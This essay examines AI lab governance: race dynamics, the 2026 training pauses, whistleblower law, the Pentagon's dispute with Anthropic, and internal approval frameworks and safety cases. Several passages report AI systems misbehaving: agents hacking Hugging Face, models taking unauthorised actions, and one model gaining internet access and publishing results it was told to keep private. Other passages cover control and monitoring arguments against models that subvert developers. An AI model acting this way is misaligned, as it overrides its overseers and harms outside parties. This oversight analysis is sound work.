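Some companies' safety frameworks, the published rules on which AI capabilities require which safeguards, take competitors' actions into account. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

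One reasonable argument for such a clause is that OpenAI protects fewer people by withholding its version of a dangerous capability if a rival has already sold one to anyone who wants it. The last condition also limits how far safety can fall. If every company kept to it, their safeguards could sink towards those of the least careful company but not below them. Without it, each company could answer a rival's cut in safeguards with a slightly larger one, which is how Armstrong and his co-authors imagine teams reaching equilibrium.

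Anthropic had gone further and promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic argued in the revised policy that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without them, the world could end up less safe. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That is close to the rule Δ/e, under which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

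To apply either policy, somebody has to judge what rivals are doing, and the R&D director is an obvious person to ask. Suppose e is 1 and the company really leads by 0.6, but the director tells the chief executive that the lead is 0.3. A company that followed the model would halve its safety level, and the chance of a disaster would rise from 40% to 70%. Even an honest director could easily argue that a rival may be closer than it looks, because companies keep their best research secret.

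### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both companies slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also put its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post, *Path to Astra*.

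The model accurately describes the burden of safety measures in this case. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitored.

According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some of its training after Claude models took unauthorised actions. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing new features, and the reassigned teams had to meet security targets before they could return to their old jobs. Axios noted that the company was not stopping altogether.

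OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These pauses disprove the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company ever delays while a rival is close. They fit more easily with the model itself. An incident can persuade a company that a disaster would be likelier or worse than it had thought, and a company that fears a disaster more will accept a greater risk of losing the race. Anthropic also slowed down only weeks after OpenAI, so neither held back for long while the other continued at full speed.

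The companies also needed a strong reason to slow down. OpenAI's responders had noticed suspicious activity in June, but the company paused its training only after its models had attacked another company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

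A pause like these would delay the director's large training runs by weeks. Because OpenAI let smaller runs continue, the director might still be able to use the time to prepare.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a group of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make their models behave as intended.

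Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic committed by itself to one of them, giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. The other two were common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that companies could slow down together without giving up their commercial advantage. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend something similar. Teams that can make an agreement no longer have to cut precautions just because they expect their rivals to.

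Rivals welcomed Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman agreed with him and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the proposal the right direction. But neither Altman nor Musk promised in these replies to slow down alone. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not restrict internal deployment, so the R&D director would lose nothing.

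Others in the industry objected that the leading companies stood to gain from the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it "a cartel by any other name", because the largest companies wanted permission to bend competition rules. Amodei had asked for government help with those rules, which can stop companies from agreeing on how fast they work. Altman said the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. The investor David Sacks asked why companies that feared superintelligence did not simply agree not to build it.

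Karpf, who believes companies should not police themselves, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote. If every company slowed down equally, the one in front would stay in front. That does not make Amodei insincere. In the model, the leader has the most room to be careful, so we would expect a leader to make this proposal whether or not it cared about the danger. In her interview, Toner said scepticism about the chief executives was reasonable, but that rules could bind the largest companies most and leave smaller ones room to catch up.

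Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for an agreement. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects including alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

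This delay is harder to explain as a reaction to an incident, and it is the best evidence in 2026 that a company will give up some of its lead for safety. It is still consistent with the model, in which a leader can be somewhat cautious. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had been behind, or if outsiders could check that the training run was otherwise ready to start. The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it appears, because customers could use some of the machines in the meantime.

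Anthropic also promised not to use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly small. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the level of capability he fears, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waiting periods would add 12 weeks. An R&D director who wanted to use each new model to build the next would have to wait two weeks each time.

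## Pressure from employees and governments

Rival managers inside the company can often see an R&D director's internal project, even when other companies can't. A manager who loses machines to the project has a strong reason to look for its weak points and may know enough to find them. That manager may be one of the people who must approve the project, or may tell the chief executive that the director's figures are too optimistic.

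But rival managers have a reason to support the system if it would speed up everyone's work. The director can also offer them machines next quarter or a vote for their own projects in return for support.

A chief executive who hears such complaints every week may stop listening. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988) that employees waste time lobbying decision-makers, so a company can do better by limiting how open its managers are to persuasion. But a chief executive who refuses to hear appeals about compute will also miss a genuine warning from a manager who lost compute.

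Legal and security teams gain less when a project fails, and they have more direct ways to stop one. Lawyers can state in writing that the project would break a law or a contract. A security team can deny the project access to data, machines or model weights. But many dangerous projects are legal, and in most companies the chief executive can overrule both teams.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should say publicly who inside them can stop a system, not just recommend that someone else stop it. It compares this with a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. It also argues that the person challenging a project should be someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it going ahead.

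Without such a rule, a director with a powerful sponsor can get past most objections. The sponsor can take the project out of ordinary review, limit who knows about it, and promote the people who help. Anthony Levandowski, who kept sending Google's test cars on forbidden routes, had the support of co-founder Larry Page.

Staff can also refuse to take part. If 90% of a 500-person research department refused, 50 people would still be willing, and a project that needed ten could go ahead. Refusal works better when the project needs most of the department or a skill that few people have.

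A single person can report a dangerous project. If 50 people know about it and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance falls to 18%, and it is probably lower if the director has chosen them for their loyalty.

### Google's Maven and Dragonfly projects

In 2017 the US Department of Defense began Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google had a contract to help, but most of its employees learned of it only in early 2018. That April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise never to build warfare technology. More than 4,000 eventually signed, a little under 5% of Google's parent company's workforce, and about a dozen employees resigned.

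In June 2018 Google announced it would not renew its Maven contract with the Pentagon when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, although it said it would still work with armed forces in other areas. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir.

Google dropped these bans in February 2025, less than seven years after employees had won them. Management could withdraw the policy without asking the employees. The new principles list no forbidden uses. In them, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google argued that democracies should lead the development of AI amid global competition over it.

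Dragonfly was a search engine Google was developing for China that would have hidden results the Chinese government censors. Only a few hundred people at Google knew about it before Ryan Gallagher revealed it in *The Intercept* in August 2018. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter demanding more openness about what they were building, and several resigned, including the research scientist Jack Poulson. Pichai publicly defended the project that October.

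Gallagher later reported that Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, had shut privacy and security staff out of important decisions. One of Gallagher's sources was Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked on the project's privacy review. Google disputed the account.

In December, Gallagher reported that Dragonfly's engineers had been using search queries from a Chinese website that Google owned, and that the privacy team had not known. The team complained, and the engineers had to stop using the data. According to Gallagher's sources, this effectively ended the project. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated it.

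If these accounts are right, the privacy team had little influence while the project was secret and much more once it was public. We can't tell how much the team achieved by itself, because by then Google also faced hostile questions from Congress, journalists and its own staff. An R&D director who built a system for internal use would have no launch in China to defend and no contract for employees to discover, so staff might never organize a petition.

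### The July 2026 letter and Jacob Coxon

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

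The signatories warned that AI systems doing AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the most advanced work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) notes that they did not ask for a pause.

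Google's employees had written to their chief executive, but the signatories of this statement included a chief executive, Dario Amodei, along with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Some of them had jobs close to that of an R&D director. A director could sincerely sign the statement and still continue a dangerous project, because the signatories asked for tools to slow every company and did not commit to changing their own work.

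Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but acknowledged that his departure alone would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, but told the *Wall Street Journal* that no company could responsibly develop AI with broadly superhuman abilities without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

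Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing its alignment methods, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed at the company. People who think a company's work is dangerous may stay because they hope to make it safer, so neither a director nor anyone relying on worried staff to stop a project can assume that those staff will leave.

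The companies slowed down afterwards, but it is hard to credit the employees with much of this. OpenAI linked its pauses to security incidents. Amodei called for the industry to slow down four days after Coxon resigned, but he gave two other reasons.

Politicians responded more visibly. A Reuters report on Senate negotiations over an AI bill linked growing alarm to Coxon's resignation; Ya Libnan reprinted it as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Before he resigned, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had urged the companies to slow down together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

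In November, when Mills reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models, lawmakers again reacted quickly. Some insiders thought new training should stop, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Representative Greg Casar wanted the employees to testify, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. But an outsider can't tell from anonymous warnings about models in general which project to stop, so somebody has to report the particular project to a person who can act on it.

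### How an employee can report a project

The employee first has to know that the project exists and see why it is dangerous. An engineer who prepares data for one part of it may not know what the finished system will do. Secrecy like that around Dragonfly makes employees even less likely to find out.

The law must then protect the person who reports. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws didn't help AI employees in 2024 because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also protects some reports of danger.

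Under SB 53, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of several ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

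The $200m project in the running example has a 1% chance of causing a $100bn accident. The damage would far exceed the threshold, but the company could dispute whether a 1% chance is material, and whether the employee had identified a specific danger or just felt uneasy about a powerful system.

Under SB 53, the employee can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't protect a report to a journalist or a post on social media. The manager may be the R&D director or somebody the director appointed.

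Large developers must therefore also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Every month they must update the person who made a report, and every quarter they must share reports with the company's officers and board members. If a report accuses one of those people of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. So the company could withhold a report from an R&D director who counts as an officer, and the board could learn of the project from someone other than the director.

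The weakest part of SB 53 may be that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Most of the engineers who built the director's system would probably fall outside the definition, even though they would know the system best.

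Those engineers would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. That might help if the company had ignored a safety framework SB 53 required it to follow, but it would do little for an engineer whose only complaint was that a lawful project was too dangerous.

An employee punished for making a protected report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, SB 53 requires the company to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. Without this requirement, a company could more easily defend itself by giving another reason, which it can nearly always do. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had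 nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Colleagues who can't tell which account is true may still keep quiet.

The risk of losing money also deters employees from speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2m in equity he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

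SB 53 prevents companies from using contracts to block reports that the act protects, but confidentiality agreements can still bind employees who speak publicly. Employees may also worry about losing unvested equity if they are dismissed. An employee who saw a one in four chance of losing $2m would expect to lose $500,000 by reporting the director's project. Stopping the project would save society $700m on average, but the employee would receive almost none of that.

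### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors. The director's engineers would no longer need a safety role to be protected when reporting a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and it was still pending in November.

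A draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte also includes whistleblower protections and independent safety audits. But it would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Whether employees would gain depends on how the bill's protections compare with the state rules it would override.

Senate negotiators have discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

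In November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The director's system would then be assessed before anyone used it. He also proposed requiring companies by law to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

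Democrats will take the majority in Congress in January 2027, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects them to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection may be one of the few AI measures with that much support.

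### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that buys AI can also push a company to remove limits on its use. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). In February 2026, after Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to agree, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on national security grounds.

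Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. One law defines such a risk largely as sabotage or other malicious conduct by an adversary. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had acted unlawfully under that law. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

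The other law is broader, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that this made no difference, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

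The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and it left Lin's ruling in place.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that a private company has a great deal of power if its unelected managers can decide which lawful orders a military system will carry out. But in this case the pressure was on a company to allow dangerous uses it had refused. Every company that sells AI to the Pentagon now knows that it can lose the department's business if it builds in restrictions.

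The direct cost to Anthropic was small. Its 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200m, less than two days' spending on compute. A smaller company that depended on military customers would find it much harder to refuse.

Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist the same pressure. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were then reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. As with Maven, the Pentagon could look for another supplier. An R&D director who wanted to build what the company had refused to build could argue that the work would otherwise go to a competitor, and would have a government department as a sponsor.

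### Investigations and the White House

Other parts of the government have been investigating AI companies. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and others, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) in Axios.

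The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents that shareholders and most employees never see, and a Senate committee can subpoena them. An executive who expects to explain an approval under oath has a reason to ask the R&D director harder questions, but also a reason to put less in writing. Hawley's inquiry followed a widely known attack, whereas investigators would have no reason to ask about the director's project unless an employee or an accident drew their attention to it.

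The federal government can act faster by controlling exports. Nolan describes a suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls and a delay in releasing OpenAI's GPT-5.6. American export rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, which might make it harder for a director to staff a project. But these rules restrict who receives a technology, so American employees could still build and run it.

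The White House has opposed broader restraints. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, and Wiblin describes him as strongly opposed to slowing frontier AI development or to any binding AI regulation. Later that month, the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A director can tell superiors that the White House wants AI developed quickly and that a federal rule against the project is unlikely to arrive before it is finished.

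Political pressure is most likely to restrain the director when someone reports the project to an official who can demand documents or go to court. A petition can help if the company has a public contract or a reputation to protect. Pressure from a customer who wants fewer restrictions, or from politicians who want to beat China, makes the project easier to approve. A secret military project would suit the director especially well, because the government would pay for it and secrecy rules would limit who knew about it and whom they could tell.

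## Approval before training, internal use and release

Outside pressure on a project depends on somebody deciding to report it. A company can avoid relying on that by requiring every project to pass a safety review at fixed points. For an AI model, the obvious points are before training, before staff use it, and before release. The R&D director could pursue dangerous research without permission to release the model, but would still need permission to train and use it.

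Three reviews offer more protection than one if the reviewers work independently. Suppose each review has a one in two chance of spotting a dangerous project. All three would miss it one time in eight, and without the release review, the other two would miss it one time in four. But if every reviewer relies on the same report from the director's department, they can all miss a danger that the report omits. The chance that all three miss the project could then stay close to one in two.

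### OpenAI's chain of approval

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on how the company would prevent harm. The internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest others. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

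The advisory group cannot block OpenAI's leaders, who may decide without it, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The rules on decision-making also don't prevent the chief executive from delegating decisions to the R&D director, who could then approve their own research programme. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information, so some might at least learn that a leader had ignored the group's advice.

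OpenAI has weaker control over the start of training. Its first required safety review comes when a model moves from research to internal deployment. OpenAI describes research as including training models, testing them and using them in isolated environments, so a director can train a model and experiment with it before that review.

The Preparedness Framework partly covers this earlier period. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could cause severe harm before release, the company picks a point during development to examine it. The advisory group decides doubtful cases. But the people best able to make these forecasts probably work for the R&D director.

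The framework also requires different safeguards depending on how dangerous a model is. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. The original framework of December 2023 had a simpler limit. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), OpenAI could not develop a model further if its risk score stayed above "high" after safeguards. In the 2025 version, the advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the group has more freedom to consider the details, but leaders can also dispute its judgment more easily.

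The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would add a check during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also describes tracking signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning and using them to decide whether to continue or change a run. Britain's AI Security Institute supports earlier checks. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage those risks.

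The Preparedness Framework covers internal deployment of an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, when it is substantially more capable than earlier ones. A director who fine-tunes an existing model for a narrow task might avoid review. If the original model was below the High threshold, the fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to think it has become significantly more capable, which the director would be among the first to know.

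OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that result from circumventing oversight. That seems aimed at a model that evades its controllers, not at an employee who gives harmful instructions to a model that follows them.

A company can also permit internal use of a model too early. In July 2026 OpenAI pulled back an unreleased model that had ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The company withdrew permission only after this behaviour, which a review should have made less likely.

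OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's November policy keeps both the advisory group and the board's safety committee.

### Four other companies

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff first tested the model and reported on its capabilities and safeguards, and experts inside and outside the company could comment. The two then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision. Anthropic also promised a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, which could catch a director who improved an old model gradually. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause.

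The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for a model that reaches certain dangerous capability levels, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind extended this to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research, which is close to what the director wants to do. But the AGI Safety Council, one of the councils that share this work, was set up under Shane Legg, the company's co-founder and chief AGI scientist. A senior researcher can judge the evidence better than most people, but may also want the project to succeed.

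Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams assess a model with the help of specialist reviewers. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards. Meta promised to stop developing a model that crossed its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. xAI's framework of August 2025 gives each major risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, an owner who is responsible for reducing it. The framework sets up no separate committee that could reject a model.

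| Company and version | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Staff and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its power over the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Governance councils | Governance councils | Senior management |
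| Meta, February 2025 | Specialist reviewers | Leadership team | Chief executive |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | No separate approver named | Chief executive |

The proposal and most of the evidence come from the teams that build and test the model. Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. These arrangements can stop a director whose chief executive has doubts, but they protect much less if the chief executive wants the project, because most of the people who could object work for the chief executive.

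### What a safety case must contain

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular activity, for example that 200 employees can use a model for six months without severe harm. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and supports each with an argument and evidence, such as test results. Reviewers can then challenge a specific step instead of debating whether the model seems safe.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), described four kinds of argument a developer could use:

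- The model is incapable of causing a catastrophe.
- It is capable, but controls around it would prevent one.
- It could get past the controls but would not try to cause harm.
- A trustworthy AI adviser judges it to be safe.

The first is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models improve.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces four claims of this sort that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research is examining at OpenAI. The claims are that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. For example, a model might never have tried to subvert anyone because it had not yet had a good opportunity.

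A safety case also has to cover the people who use the model. The Preparedness Framework separates harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. For malicious users, it suggests a company might claim that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors would catch misuse in time, or that only people the company trusts have access. For a helpful-only model inside a research department, the company would probably rely heavily on trust. If the R&D director were a trusted user, the company would be counting the director as a safeguard in its safety case.

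The argument should also state the conditions under which it would no longer hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to a written justification of this kind for accepting a risk. An argument might depend, for instance, on only 200 people using the model and on the model being unable to start training runs. If the director connected the model to the training cluster, reviewers would have to reconsider the argument, but they could do so only if they knew about the change.

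OpenAI is working towards full safety cases. It admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings unpredicted behaviour. Under its existing framework, the advisory group can call the evidence inadequate, but only the chief executive or the board can refuse approval on that basis.

In other industries, someone outside the company can refuse approval. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore installations to submit a safety case to the government's safety regulator, and they could not run an installation unless the regulator accepted it.

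A safety case can go badly wrong when nobody checks it properly. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open in the safety case it prepared. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the case anyway, and an independent adviser failed to challenge it. Haddon-Cave concluded that almost everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Staff at a frontier AI company may make the same assumption about a model they use every day, despite the company's shorter history.

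### How biologists get permission

Other industries also do research that could hurt people before any product exists. Stix and colleagues examined the rules for biological agents, chemicals, pesticides, experimental reactors, aircraft, drugs and medical devices. They concentrated on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides because, as with AI, harm from these can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. The common features they found included risk assessments, limits on who inside an organisation may use the material, and confidential disclosure of safety information. They recommended that AI companies set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions about internal use.

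Regulations in these industries do not always cover the research itself. American chemical law requires a company to notify the government at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical commercially. But a company can make small quantities for research without giving notice, as long as a technically qualified person supervises the work. Under a similar rule for AI companies, the R&D director would be an obvious choice of supervisor.

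Biology has stricter rules at the research stage. An American university or institute that receives support from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work with engineered genetic material must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee must have at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution. Its members consider how dangerous the organism is, what containment it needs, whether the laboratory and its procedures are suitable, and whether the staff have the right training.

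Many experiments with dangerous microbes or genetically modified animals may not begin until the committee approves them. The committee can refuse or insist on better containment. Less risky work can start as soon as the scientist notifies the committee, and some work needs no notice. A few experiments, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors rely on to treat infections with it, also need NIH's approval. Committee members cannot review their own projects.

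If an AI company followed these biosafety rules, the R&D director would need approval before the first dangerous experiment and could not vote on the decision. Two of the reviewers would come from outside the company. But biosafety committees concentrate on whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely, not on whether anyone should do it, so a similar committee at an AI company might approve a terrible idea if the director had excellent computer security.

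Private companies can also fall outside the system, because NIH's rules apply only to institutions that take NIH grants. A separate law on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins applies regardless of who funds the work. It requires registration, background checks and, for some experiments, the government's permission.

A US policy due to take effect in May 2025 would have required universities and funding agencies to give extra scrutiny to research that might make a pathogen more dangerous. One day before it was to start, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. He gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy, but the office missed the deadline. The halt did not apply to research without federal funding, so he also asked for a plan to cover it.

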